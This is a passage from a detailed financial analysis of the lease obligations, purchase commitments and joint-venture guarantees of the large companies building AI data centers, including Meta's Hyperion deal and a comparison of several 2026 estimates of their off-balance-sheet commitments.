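A lease cannot begin until the building is usable, and many things can delay that. Van Nieuwerburgh put the average wait for a grid connection at four years and listed equipment shortages and local opposition among the other risks. BTW Media added late turbines and transformers, disputed permits and changes to cooling designs.

A delay normally postpones the liability without removing it. If the landlord in the example finishes a year late, the $15 billion stays in the notes until June 2029, when the tenant records its $10.4 billion liability. During that extra year, the total for leases not yet commenced is $15 billion higher than if the building had been finished on time. Some of the growth in the five companies' figures could therefore come from late buildings rather than new contracts, and the notes do not show how much.

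Oracle's schedule looks the tightest. It recorded $23 billion of right-of-use assets from new leases in the year to May 2026. To start all its future leases by May 2029, it would have to record an average of $52 billion to $57 billion a year, more than twice as much. Microsoft recorded $29 billion in its last fiscal year and has seven years to start its future leases. If discounting reduces their value by about a quarter, as it does for Microsoft's finance leases that have already begun, it would record an average of about $35 billion a year. These averages ignore any leases the companies sign from now on, and neither company has published the value of the leases it expects to begin each year.

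Large sites often open in stages, so a campus can be partly on the balance sheet and partly in the notes. The Next Web (2026) reported that Oracle had delivered 42 percent of the capacity at Abilene, Texas, the main site of the Stargate project with OpenAI, by June and planned to deliver another 35 percent within three months. These percentages are only a loose guide to how many leases have commenced, because they measure what Oracle has delivered rather than what a landlord has handed over to Oracle.

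A lease can also end before it begins. The contract may let the tenant withdraw if the landlord misses a deadline, or it may take full effect only once certain conditions are met. If the lease falls through, its amount disappears from the notes without becoming a lease liability, though the tenant may owe compensation. Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do not mention any such lease in their latest notes, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because they publish only the remaining total and don't list cancellations.

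Microsoft is the only one of the three to attach a warning to its figure, stating that some of the arrangements in its $329.1 billion are "subject to certain contractual conditions being met". It did not explain the conditions or, as BTW Media (2026) pointed out, disclose how much of the sum depends on them. A year earlier, Microsoft (2025) reported $92.7 billion of future leases, also with terms of 1 to 20 years, and did not mention any conditions.

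The new wording does not make clear whether the one-year rise of $236 billion comes entirely from firm contracts. Microsoft may have begun to include agreements that it would previously have left out, or it may have signed more contracts with conditions attached. Either way, $329.1 billion is the most Microsoft would pay under the lease terms it has counted, and the firm part is smaller by an unknown amount.

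## How to read the purchase commitments

The other $1.55 trillion of the August total consists of contracts to buy goods and services, and Alphabet accounts for $811 billion of it. These contracts are harder to compare than leases. ASC 842 sets out how a tenant counts its future rent, but no American rule sets out in the same detail how a buyer adds up its orders, so two companies with identical contracts can publish very different totals.

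### What companies have to disclose

ASC 440, the accounting standard on commitments, requires a company to disclose a purchase contract in detail in the notes to its accounts if the company cannot cancel it, more than a year remains, and the two sides negotiated it as part of financing the supplier's plant. For example, a memory maker might need a customer's four-year promise to buy before a bank will lend it money for a factory. The customer must then disclose the fixed amount it has to pay in total and, where it can, for each of the next five years.

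A contract counts as non-cancellable here even if the buyer can leave, as long as leaving requires the supplier's permission, a very unlikely event, a replacement contract with the same supplier, or a penalty so large that the buyer will almost certainly stay.

In the section on a company's future cash needs, the SEC requires management to describe the material cash requirements that arise from known contracts, and to separate the next 12 months from later years. Until 2021, the SEC also required a table of contractual obligations in the annual report. For that table, the SEC defined a purchase obligation as a legally binding agreement that fixed all significant terms, including quantity, price and approximate timing. Companies must still discuss these obligations, but they now have more freedom in how they present them.

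Companies differ most in how they treat open purchase orders, which are orders the supplier has not yet completed. Some orders bind the buyer from the first day, while others let it cancel until a month before shipment. A large company has many open orders, and checking the terms of each takes far more work than including them all or leaving them all out.

Suppose a firm has three contracts. It has agreed to buy at least $100 million of memory a year for three years, though it expects to buy $150 million a year. It has ordered $40 million of servers and can cancel for a 10 percent fee. It also expects to use $60 million of electricity over three years under a contract with no minimum. The firm could defend any of these totals (in millions of dollars):

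| Contract | Expected purchases | Minimums plus open orders | Unavoidable payments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 450 | 300 | 300 |
| Servers | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Electricity | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 550 | 340 | 304 |

Alphabet's method resembles the middle column. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter includes open purchase orders, counts flexible contracts only up to their minimum quantities or prices, and leaves out energy agreements with no fixed or minimum commitment. Reddit uses a narrower definition. Its note *11. Commitments and Contingencies* lists $372 million of "non-cancellable purchase obligations" at the end of 2025, mainly for cloud computing, with $207 million due in 2026 and the rest by 2028.

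### Why Alphabet has two totals

For Alphabet, Schürmann used $811.0 billion, management's figure for all material purchase commitments and other contractual obligations on June 30, 2026. The note on commitments in the same filing gives $707.0 billion, which covers only contracts with more than a year left. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*, an article on Morgan Stanley's research, gave $707 billion as Google's total.

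The difference of $104.0 billion should therefore consist of contracts that end within a year, including most of the open purchase orders. The $811 billion figure is better for counting everything the company has promised to buy. With the $707 billion figure, Schürmann's total for the five companies would have been $2.54 trillion. Adding the two figures would count the $707 billion twice, because it is part of the $811 billion.

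Axios also reported that Google's commitments were $72.5 billion in 2025. That figure cannot be the year-end amount from the note, where Alphabet disclosed only $7.7 billion, all for content licences. If the bank took it from management's wider total, the matching figure for June is $811 billion, and the commitments grew elevenfold instead of tenfold.

### The jump in the second quarter

Three months earlier, Alphabet (2026) had reported total commitments of $332.4 billion, including $232.7 billion in the note. Management also stated how much was due within a year: $138.0 billion in March and $200.7 billion in June. If everything outside the note falls due within a year, these figures are enough to split each total into three parts (in billions of dollars):

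| | March 31, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts ending within a year | 99.7 | 104.0 | +4.3 |
| Longer contracts, payments due within a year | 38.3 | 96.7 | +58.4 |
| Longer contracts, payments due later | 194.4 | 610.3 | +415.9 |
| Total | 332.4 | 811.0 | +478.6 |

Longer contracts account for 99 percent of the increase, while ordinary short-term orders hardly changed. The increase equals about a fifth of the five companies' combined growth in leases and purchase commitments since 2021.

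A change of definition probably doesn't explain the rise between March and June, because Alphabet described the contents of the total in the same words both times. The earlier rise, between December and March, is less reliable. In December the note covered only content licences, but by March it also covered supply agreements and energy contracts running as late as 2047. Alphabet is unlikely to have signed all of those in three months, so it may have started to include contracts it had previously left out.

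Commitments also grow when contracts get longer, so the increase doesn't mean that Alphabet plans to buy 2.4 times as much equipment as it did in March. A company that buys $40 billion of chips a year and orders three months ahead has about $10 billion of commitments at any time. If it signs a four-year contract for the same yearly quantity, its commitments rise to $160 billion, although its yearly purchases haven't changed.

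Longer contracts make sense for both buyers and suppliers when factories are full. Alphabet described its supply agreements as a way to secure future production capacity. Morgan Stanley researchers quoted by Axios pointed out that suppliers can borrow against purchase commitments from companies with good credit ratings and build capacity before those companies pay anything.

Alphabet's purchase commitments grew more slowly in the third quarter. They were $924.4 billion on September 30, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the company's 10-Q for that quarter. That is $113 billion more than in June, assuming the figure is again the wider total. Leases that had not begun rose from $91 billion to $130.5 billion. Replacing only Alphabet's row in Schürmann's table with the two September amounts brings the five-company total to $2.8 trillion.

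### What Alphabet is buying and when it pays

Alphabet does not list the products or suppliers. Its broadest category is technical infrastructure, which it defines elsewhere in the filing as servers, network equipment, and data center land and buildings. The long-term supply agreements also cover parts for inventory, meaning goods that Alphabet will sell. Alphabet says these agreements make up the "significant majority" of the $707 billion but gives no percentage.

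Press reports are more specific. 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速！未履行采购承诺飙升至8110亿美元 算力扩张进入新阶段* (2026), a Chinese article on the filing, lists chips, data centers, electricity, inventory and content licences. Axios's list of chips, memory and networking gear covers seven companies together, so it is only indirect evidence of what Alphabet has ordered.

The inventory part has changed recently. In its 2025 annual report, Alphabet linked inventory costs to the devices it sells, such as Pixel phones. By June 2026, it was also selling systems built around its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), and its inventory had grown from $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion in six months. TPU systems are the most likely reason, because phone sales would be very unlikely to require four times as much stock.

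Energy contracts run for much longer than the others, with terms of two to 26 years and obligations up to 2054. They generally contain a take-or-pay clause, under which the buyer pays for a minimum quantity even if it doesn't use it. If the minimum were $10 million of electricity a year and a data center opened late and used only $6 million worth, Alphabet would still pay $10 million. The contracts also carry substantial fees for early termination.

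Content licences are mainly for YouTube, and Alphabet pays for most of them in quarterly instalments until early 2030.

Of the $811 billion, $200.7 billion falls due by the end of June 2027. Alphabet expects suppliers and licensors to fulfil most of the other contracts by the end of 2030. Spread evenly over those three and a half years, the remaining $610.3 billion would come to $174 billion a year, or slightly less excluding the later energy payments. The schedule is therefore fairly steady, though payments could shift between years depending on when suppliers deliver.

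### Oracle's $13 billion

Oracle's purchase commitments of $13 billion look far too small for its building plans. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example of an AI data center, the equipment costs about twice as much as the building and its power infrastructure. Oracle's future leases should be worth roughly $156 billion to $172 billion when they begin, so equipping those buildings at that ratio would cost well over $300 billion. Lease value is only a rough substitute for building cost, but by this estimate the commitments would cover about 4 percent of the equipment.

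Oracle may order later than Alphabet. Its leases start at different times over three years, and a company that buys servers long before the building is ready risks owning outdated chips. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Spread over three years, the equipment would cost more than $110 billion a year, and $13 billion would cover only about six weeks of that.

Some of Oracle's orders may therefore be missing from the count, perhaps because Oracle includes only those it cannot cancel. A narrow figure can be misleading. In its own note, Alphabet disclosed $7.7 billion at the end of 2025, less than Oracle's $13 billion, yet it spent $80.6 billion on capital expenditure in the next six months.

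Oracle also might not buy all the equipment itself. Customers could install their own chips in its data centers, or suppliers could rent chips to it. Equipment leases that have not begun would then be counted with the other leases, although Oracle describes its $260 billion of leases as almost entirely for data centers.

A reader can test the explanation about definitions by checking whether Oracle's note covers only non-cancellable contracts. Testing the other two explanations would require Oracle to publish more about its orders and its customers' equipment. Until then, $13 billion is a poor guide to what Oracle still has to buy, and the gap between Oracle's figure and Alphabet's $811 billion should not count as evidence that Oracle is more cautious.

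### How much of the total is for AI

Many reports treat the whole sum as AI spending. *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026) presented the $811 billion as part of a push to secure AI infrastructure. Alphabet used that label when it said it would spend some of the $49.5 billion it raised from share sales in June to "scale AI infrastructure and global compute", but did not use it for its purchase commitments.

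Supply agreements make up a majority of $707 billion, according to the filing, which puts them above $353 billion, or 44 percent of all Alphabet's purchase commitments. This is a loose minimum, and the real share is probably much higher, since Alphabet called the majority "significant". Content licences are clearly not AI infrastructure, but they make up only about 1 percent of the total if they have stayed near $7.7 billion. Alphabet does not give an amount for energy.

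The AI share would still be uncertain even with an exact figure for supply agreements. Alphabet's servers run Search, YouTube and Gmail as well as its Gemini models. Search now relies heavily on AI, so whether a server for Search counts as an AI purchase depends on the definition. Some of the inventory parts could also be for phones.

The timing of the increase is better evidence that the commitments are related to AI. Alphabet's commitments rose by 144 percent in the three months of the second quarter of 2026, while its revenue was 24 percent higher than a year earlier. Ordinary growth cannot explain that increase. Longer contracts and more expensive components can explain some of it, but the AI boom is the obvious reason a buyer would accept either. It is therefore reasonable to say that most of Alphabet's commitments are related to AI, but not to give a percentage.

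The label "AI commitments" fits Meta better than it fits the five companies together. A Chinese news report on Meta's latest filing attributed most of that company's commitments, including its leases, to AI computing and infrastructure. Amazon also runs a large retail business and a video service that licenses films and sport, so some of its $148 billion in commitments may have little to do with AI. Leases may also serve other purposes, because a data center can host a retailer's website as easily as a chatbot. "Commitments of the companies building AI infrastructure" is a clumsier label but a more accurate one.

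### Two ways to count the same money twice

The purchase commitments overlap with forecasts of capital expenditure. An order for a server is a commitment, and the later payment for it counts as capital expenditure. 金融界 described Alphabet's purchase commitments as separate from its 2026 capital expenditure budget of $195 billion to $205 billion. Alphabet does report the two separately, but much of the same money is counted in both.

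Alphabet had spent $80.6 billion of its 2026 budget by the end of June, leaving $114 billion to $124 billion. Adding this to the $811 billion gives as much as $935 billion. About $29 billion of the remaining budget was for equipment Alphabet had already received but not yet paid for, which was no longer a purchase commitment. The other $85 billion to $95 billion could overlap entirely with the commitments. The true sum is therefore between $840 billion and $935 billion, depending on the overlap and assuming Alphabet pays for the equipment it had already received by December.

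Alphabet spent another $51.4 billion in the third quarter and needed to spend $63 billion to $73 billion more in the fourth to meet its plan, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Some of that money was probably for orders in the September commitments as well.

Purchase commitments and capital expenditure budgets never overlap completely. Electricity and content licences are running costs, and parts for TPU systems that Alphabet sells go into inventory, so none of these counts as capital expenditure. Alphabet's budget also includes equipment and construction it has not yet ordered. But the overlap is large enough that the $2.7 trillion of commitments cannot be added to Bert Flossbach's spending forecasts for 2026 to 2028, which come to at least $2.65 trillion. The resulting total of more than $5 trillion would count some spending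 twice.

Contracts between the five companies can also be counted twice. In August 2025, for example, Reuters reported that Meta had agreed to pay Google more than $10 billion over six years for cloud computing. Meta would normally count the unpaid part of such a contract as a purchase commitment, as Reddit does with its cloud contracts. Suppose $10 billion is still unpaid and Google has ordered $6 billion of chips to provide the service. The two companies' commitments then add up to $16 billion, but only $6 billion will go outside the group.

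This one contract would inflate the August total by only about 0.4 percent. Other contracts between the five could add to that, but an outsider cannot remove the overlap because Alphabet does not name suppliers in its figures.

Double counting increases as a total includes more companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI developer Anthropic has committed to buying at least five gigawatts of computing capacity from Google. Schürmann's total is unaffected because Anthropic is not one of the five companies it covers, but a total that included AI developers would count both this contract and Google's own orders for the equipment. Morgan Stanley's $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments has a similar problem because it includes the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom. When a hyperscaler orders chips from Nvidia and Nvidia orders the memory for them, both orders include the cost of the memory.

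## How to find what the total leaves out: joint ventures and guarantees

The August total of $2.646 trillion is also incomplete. A hyperscaler can rent a data center from a separate company that borrowed the money to build it. The rent should appear among the hyperscaler's leases not yet commenced, but Schürmann's ten numbers include neither the other company's debt nor any guarantee the hyperscaler gave the lenders.

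### How the structure works

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an international institution owned by central banks, published a short description of such deals in March. According to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), whose authors give their own views and not necessarily the bank's, a common version works like this:

1. Investors set up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns and finances one project. It buys or builds the data center.
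2. Outside investors provide most of the vehicle's equity, and the hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake.
3. The vehicle borrows the rest through private placements, which are sales of debt to a small group of large investors such as private credit funds.
4. The hyperscaler signs a long lease or agrees to buy computing capacity, and the vehicle uses this income to pay its lenders.
5. The hyperscaler may also give guarantees. If its own credit rating is good, they can help the vehicle's debt to get a good rating too.

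The hyperscaler thus pays for the building over many years instead of upfront. The BIS paper calls this "shadow borrowing" because the promises work much like debt but mostly stay off the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

### When a company has to consolidate a vehicle

To consolidate another company means to add all its assets and debts to one's own balance sheet, as if the two were a single firm. Normally, the owner with most of the votes consolidates. Votes are a poor guide for a vehicle that has very little equity and a lot of debt, because contracts settle most of what matters. Accountants call such a vehicle a variable interest entity. Under American rules, a company must consolidate it if both of these are true:

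- The company has the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's economic results.
- It has to bear losses, or may receive gains, that could be significant for the vehicle.

A small stake alone therefore does not keep a vehicle off the balance sheet. A tenant with 20 percent of the equity and a large guarantee could easily meet the condition on losses, so the outcome often depends on who has the power.

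Suppose a vehicle owns a $10 billion data center, with $9 billion of debt and $1 billion of equity. The tenant holds 20 percent of the equity. Before any lease begins, the vehicle affects the tenant's balance sheet as follows (in billions of dollars):

| | Tenant does not consolidate | Tenant consolidates |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | 0 | 10 |
| Investment in the vehicle | 0.2 | 0 |
| Debt | 0 | 9 |
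| Equity belonging to outside investors | 0 | 0.8 |
| Equity belonging to the tenant's shareholders | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Consolidation adds $9 billion of debt to the tenant's balance sheet but doesn't change its shareholders' equity or the lenders' rights. If the lenders could claim only the vehicle's assets before, they still couldn't claim the tenant's.

### Meta's Hyperion project

Meta owned all of Hyperion, its Louisiana campus, when construction began in December 2024. In October 2025 it kept 20 percent, and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took the other 80 percent. Meta (2025) put the cost of the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections at about $27 billion, which the partners share in proportion to their stakes. Meta contributed the land and the unfinished buildings, and Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. Meta received about $3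 billion from the venture.

Most of the outside money is borrowed. The bond raised $27.3 billion at 6.58 percent interest and matures in 2049, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, who calculated that debt makes up 90 percent of the funding. The asset manager PIMCO bought almost $18 billion of the bond. The bond raised more than Blue Owl's share of the construction cost, which is $21.6 billion. The difference probably goes mainly towards interest of about $1.8 billion a year, while no rent is due until 2029.

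It is not entirely clear which company owes this money. Van Nieuwerburgh treated the bond as the joint venture's debt, but Meta described it as part of the capital that Blue Owl was raising. If the borrower is a Blue Owl company above the venture, consolidating the venture would add the data center to Meta's assets, matched mainly by Blue Owl's stake rather than the bond. The table above would then overstate the effect on Meta's debt.

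Meta did not consolidate the venture, because it concluded that it lacks the necessary power over it. In its March 2026 accounts, Meta argued that decisions about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties, affect the venture most. Meta does not control those decisions. It manages the construction and the finished property, but it judged that this work matters less.

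This reasoning is more plausible than it may seem, because the quality of property management has little effect on the venture's income as long as Meta stays and pays a fixed rent. If Meta leaves, the venture's results depend on who rents or buys the campus next. But Meta is the only tenant and decides whether to stay. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that Meta bears the risk of construction delays and cost overruns.

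Meta confirms in its accounts that the $12.3 billion of leases starting in 2029 are for Hyperion. The rent averages about $3.1 billion a year for the first four years, after which Meta can leave.

That freedom creates a problem for the lenders, because four years of rent come to less than half of the bond. If the borrower repaid the bond in equal yearly instalments over the 20 years the leases could run, about $24 billion would still be outstanding in 2033, when the first leases end. Meta solved this with a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if the campus is worth less than an agreed sum when Meta leaves. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credited the guarantee with setting off a bidding war among lenders.

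### What Meta would owe if it left

The agreed sum, or threshold, is about $28 billion for the whole campus at first and falls over time. Van Nieuwerburgh gives the formula for the payment:

payment = max(0, guaranteed value − sale value)

If Meta left while the threshold was still $28 billion and the campus sold for half of that, it would owe $14 billion. These are the payments at other prices, in billions of dollars:

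| Sale value | Meta's payment |
|---|---|
| 28 or more | 0 |
| 21 | 7 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 7 | 21 |

The actual payment on a sale at half the guaranteed value would probably be lower, because the threshold will have fallen by the time the first leases end. Meta has not published the schedule for that decline. If the threshold fell in line with the debt, to the $24 billion estimated above, a sale at half that amount in 2033 would cost Meta $12 billion.

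With the $14 billion added to the rent, Meta would have paid about $26 billion for four years, nearly the cost of building the campus. But it would avoid about $49 billion of rent for the other 16 years, so leaving could still make sense if Meta no longer needed the space.

Meta's accounts describe the shortfall property by property, so a building that holds its value may not make up for one that doesn't. Suppose two buildings each have a threshold of $5 billion, and one is now worth $6 billion and the other $2 billion. Together they are $2 billion below their combined threshold, but Meta would owe $3 billion if it left both and the contract allowed no offsetting.

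The guarantee also lasts only for the first 16 years of operations, which include the four dates when Meta can decline to renew (2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045). If Meta renews every time, the last lease ends in 2049, the year the bond matures, and the lenders no longer need the guarantee.

### Why Meta recorded no liability for the guarantee

Under American rules, a tenant records a liability for a residual value guarantee only if it will probably have to pay. Meta judged payment "not probable", so it recorded no liability for the guarantee. It also left out the rent for the renewal periods, because it is not reasonably certain to renew.

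The later rent and the guarantee can both be left out, as Moody's pointed out in the February report covered by Lichtenberg. If Meta is 60 percent likely to renew, the later rent is left out because the likelihood is below Moody's 70 percent threshold. The guarantee is also left out because the 40 percent chance that Meta leaves is too low to count as probable.

Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum" and argues that one of the two obligations is certain to arise. That is slightly too strong, because although Meta is certain to either renew or leave, it owes nothing further if it leaves and the campus sells for more than the threshold. The criticism still holds for the expected cost. If there is a 40 percent chance that Meta leaves and has to pay $14 billion, the guarantee has an expected cost of $5.6 billion, but Meta's balance sheet shows zero.

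The two risks are also likely to occur together. Meta has the most reason to leave if demand for AI computing collapses, and a collapse would reduce what anyone else would pay for the campus.

The accounting for the same guarantee can differ depending on the contract it is in. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, a company has to record a standalone guarantee at fair value, but a tenant can wait to record a guarantee that is part of a lease until payment becomes probable.

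### Which parts of the deal the institute's total includes

Meta's $279 billion of leases not yet commenced should include the first four years of rent for Hyperion, though Meta doesn't list the individual leases. The other parts are mostly missing (in billions of dollars):

| Part of the deal | Amount | In the August total? |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the first four years | 12.3 | Yes, as leases not yet commenced |
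| Rent for the other 16 years, if it stays the same | 49 | No |
| Residual value guarantee | up to 28 | No |
| Bond | 27.3 | No |
| Construction money Meta still has to contribute | about 3.3 | Unclear |
| Meta's stake | 2.4 | No, already an asset on its balance sheet |

Adding all these amounts to the total would count much of the same money several times, because the rent pays off the bond and the guarantee replaces rent that Meta decides not to pay. A worst-case figure is the guarantee plus the first four years of rent, or about $40 billion. Meta's own "maximum exposure to loss" is higher, at $46.0 billion, because it also includes the company's stake and its remaining construction payments.

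When the leases begin, part of the deal will move onto the balance sheet. Assuming a 5 percent discount rate and rent paid at the end of each year, four years of rent at Hyperion would create a lease liability of about $10.9 billion, only 40 percent of the bond.

After giving the total, Schürmann warned that certain structures may allow companies to keep some investments off their balance sheets, and referred to an earlier paper from the institute, *Gute Freunde kann niemand trennen* ("No one can separate good friends"), published in 2025. A footnote gives joint ventures as an example. According to the footnote, companies don't have to recognize non-controlling interests in them if the auditors confirm this under the accounting standards. This wording is too broad, because Meta does record its own 20 percent stake but leaves out the venture's assets and debts.

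The August study doesn't estimate how much money such structures involve. Morgan Stanley's August count does include guarantees, according to 金融界.

### A second deal in El Paso

Meta used almost the same structure in July 2026 for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. Meta (2026) announced that funds managed by BlackRock would own 80 percent.

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Outside owner | Blue Owl funds, 80 percent | BlackRock funds, 80 percent |
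| Development cost | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| Debt | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Guarantee threshold at first | $28 billion | $13 billion |
| First lease term | 4 years | 4 years |
| Longest possible term | 20 years | 20 years |
| Expected opening | 2029 | 2028 |

The law firm Milbank (2026), which advised the banks, put the El Paso debt at $12.6 billion. In both deals the threshold starts slightly above the amount borrowed. This supports Van Nieuwerburgh's view that the partners set the Hyperion guarantee so that the lenders would be repaid even if Meta left.

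If Meta left the El Paso campus and it sold for half the original threshold, Meta would owe $6.5 billion. As at Hyperion, the guarantee covers the first 16 years and the threshold falls over time.

The August total includes none of the El Paso rent, because Schürmann used Meta's June 30 accounts and Meta announced the deal on July 28. Meta's September figure for future leases should include the rent. If the ratio of rent to construction cost is the same as at Hyperion, rent for the first four years would total about $6.4 billion.

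### Finding such deals in the filings

A reader who checks only the notes used for the August total will probably miss the guarantees. Meta describes Hyperion in its note on investments in private companies and does not mention the guarantee in its note on commitments. Useful search terms are "variable interest entity", "primary beneficiary" (the party that has to consolidate the entity), "residual value guarantee" and "maximum exposure to loss".

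Maximum exposure is what a company would lose if everything went wrong at once, including money it has already spent, so it is not a forecast of future payments. It can also overlap with the institute's total. Of Meta's $46.0 billion maximum exposure to Hyperion, $12.3 billion is rent that the lease figure should already include.

Filings can also contain early signs of a deal. In March 2026, Meta listed $1.48 billion of unfinished data centers and land as held for sale, saying it expected to contribute them to a third party and develop data centers together. These were probably the El Paso assets, which were worth about $2.3 billion by the time the deal was announced. Meta had also classed its Hyperion assets as held for sale before it transferred them.

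Some guarantees cover cloud capacity rather than buildings. In its note on commitments for March, Meta disclosed that it might have to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years. The amount falls if the cloud provider can sell the capacity to other customers, so Meta in effect covers the risk that nobody else wants it. Meta reported this separately from its $237.7 billion of non-cancellable commitments, so a reader who copied only the larger figure would leave it out.

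This promise and the two residual value guarantees come to at most $56 billion, about 2 percent of the August total but 9 percent of Meta's part of it. Including them would not change the total much, but they come from only one of the five companies. To cover the whole group, the reader would have to search the other four companies' filings for similar promises.

### Is the accounting justified?

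Meta presents the joint ventures as a way to build faster and keep its options open, and this is partly right. A company that doesn't know how much computing power it will need in 2035 benefits from being able to leave, and the outside owners bear the risk of what the campus will be worth after the guarantee ends. Meta pays for these benefits through higher financing costs. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that the Hyperion bond costs $5.7 billion more in interest over its life than Meta's ordinary bonds would have.

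David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at Moody's, told Lichtenberg that the hyperscalers had not yet received the services that would trigger a liability, and that it was not as if they "have avoided a liability through structuring". He was discussing ordinary leases that have not begun, and this is a good reason to leave those out. It works less well for Hyperion's guarantee, which can stay off the balance sheet even after Meta has moved in.

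According to *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026), Meta's auditor, EY, listed the decision not to consolidate as a "key audit matter" in Meta's 2025 annual report. Such an entry identifies a judgment that was especially difficult to audit. It does not mean that the auditor disagreed with the result, though the article calls it a warning. The rules require consolidation only when a company has both power over the venture and exposure to significant gains or losses from it, and Meta can reasonably argue that it lacks the power.

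Critics object more to the result than to Meta's reading of the rules. Van Nieuwerburgh calls the practice "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that companies choose a structure because of how the rules treat it. In this view, hyperscalers accept higher financing costs because investors place a higher value on companies with little debt and few buildings. The rating agency S&P counted neither the later rent nor the guarantee in Meta's adjusted debt, but Moody's said it might add an amount based on the cash it expects a company to pay.

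The bond's price gives the critics some support. At the sale, its yield was 1.2 percentage points above that of Meta's own bonds, but it then fell from 6.58 to 5.68 percent as the price rose. Unless yields in general fell by a similar amount, investors soon came to see the bond as almost as safe as Meta's own debt. This suggests they were relying mainly on Meta's credit rather than on the value of the building in Louisiana.

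The rules have also changed in Meta's favor. Before 2010, the party that bore most of a vehicle's expected losses generally had to consolidate it, even without the power to run it. Under that test, Meta would have found it harder to keep the joint venture off its balance sheet, because its guarantee covers most of any fall in the campus's value during the first 16 years.

Some critics compare these deals with the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis. In The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), Sa-Pyung Sean Shin used Hyperion to argue that people in the AI boom have forgotten a lesson of that crisis about moving risks off balance sheets. The European Central Bank has also drawn a parallel with the subprime bubble (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

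The comparison with banks' pre-2008 vehicles fits Hyperion's accounting better than its funding. Many of those vehicles held long-term mortgage securities but borrowed for only weeks or months, so they ran out of money when lenders stopped renewing the loans. Hyperion's bond runs until 2049 and the borrower repays it gradually, which makes a sudden funding crisis much less likely. The BIS paper warns of refinancing pressure at vehicles like Hyperion, but that applies mainly to those with shorter loans. At Hyperion, the greater danger is that Meta leaves during a slump in AI and has to pay for the data center's fall in value when its own business is under strain.

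## How to compare the estimate with other counts

Several other organizations counted the big technology companies' off-balance-sheet commitments in 2026, and their totals range from $662 billion to more than $3 trillion. They mostly worked from the same filings, but their totals differ because they chose different companies, items and reporting dates, and because the commitments grew very fast between counts.

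### The counts side by side

Moody's counted only leases, as Lichtenberg reported in February. In July, *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* (Yamada, 2026) reported the Japanese newspaper Nikkei's count of leases and purchase contracts. The Wall Street Journal published a count in mid-August, which the research firm MacroMicro summarized before making its own. 金融界 and Axios covered Morgan Stanley's figures later that month. In November the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, published its first count, which *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes.

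| Count | Published in 2026 | Companies | Figures from | Items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | February | The five hyperscalers | End of 2025 | Leases not yet commenced | $662 billion |
| Nikkei | July 21 | The five | March 2026 (Oracle: May) | Leases not yet commenced and purchase contracts, with some estimates | $1.65 trillion |
| Schürmann | August | The five | June 2026 (Oracle: May) | Leases not yet commenced and other obligations | $2.646 trillion |
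| Wall Street Journal | Mid-August | The five, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and SpaceX | Probably June 2026 | Leases not yet commenced and purchase commitments, perhaps more | Over $3 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | August 25 | The five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Latest filings in August | Leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and other support | Over $3.1 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | November 13 | The same seven | June 2026 | Leases not yet commenced, take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | Over $3 trillion |

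(AMD makes chips. SpaceX builds rockets but now also sells computing power.)

The Fed published its count most recently, but the figures come from the same quarter as the August counts, so its total is not evidence that the commitments stopped growing after the summer.

### From Moody's leases to Schürmann's total

Moody's and Schürmann covered the same five companies, and both gave a figure for leases not yet commenced, so growth is easy to separate from differences in scope. These leases rose from $662 billion to $1,096 billion in about six months, an increase of $434 billion, or 66 percent. The remaining $1,550 billion of the difference between the two totals consists of purchase commitments and similar contracts, which Moody's left out.

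Moody's figure also helps to show when the growth happened, since Schürmann gives only the start and end values. The five companies' future leases rose by $594 billion in the four and a half years to the end of 2025, and by another $434 billion in the next six months. Those six months account for more than two-fifths of the five-year increase.

The same Moody's report contains a larger figure, $969 billion, for all future lease payments. About $307 billion of that is for leases that had already begun, which the companies record as liabilities at present value. Adding the full $969 billion to the balance sheets would count those leases twice.

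### Why Nikkei's total is a trillion dollars lower

Nikkei published its total of $1.65 trillion for the same five companies about three weeks before Schürmann's study appeared. In those three weeks, four of the five reported results for the quarter to June. Nikkei had to use March figures for those four, and Yamada warned that the total might rise with the new reports.

Yamada gave separate amounts for Oracle and Meta, which is enough to locate most of the gap (in billions of dollars, with the amount for the other three companies calculated as the remainder):

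| Company | Nikkei | Schürmann | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 273 | 273 | 0 |
| Meta | about 420 | 628 | about 208 |
| Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft | about 957 | 1,745 | about 788 |
| All five | 1,650 | 2,646 | about 996 |

Oracle is useful for comparing the two counts because both used its accounts for the end of May. Their figures for the company agree to within a billion dollars, which suggests that Nikkei and Schürmann added up the same two items, at least where the company's filing gave both.

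The largest part of the gap comes from Alphabet, whose purchase commitments rose by $479 billion between March and June. That increase and the $208 billion at Meta together account for $687 billion, or just over two-thirds of the gap.

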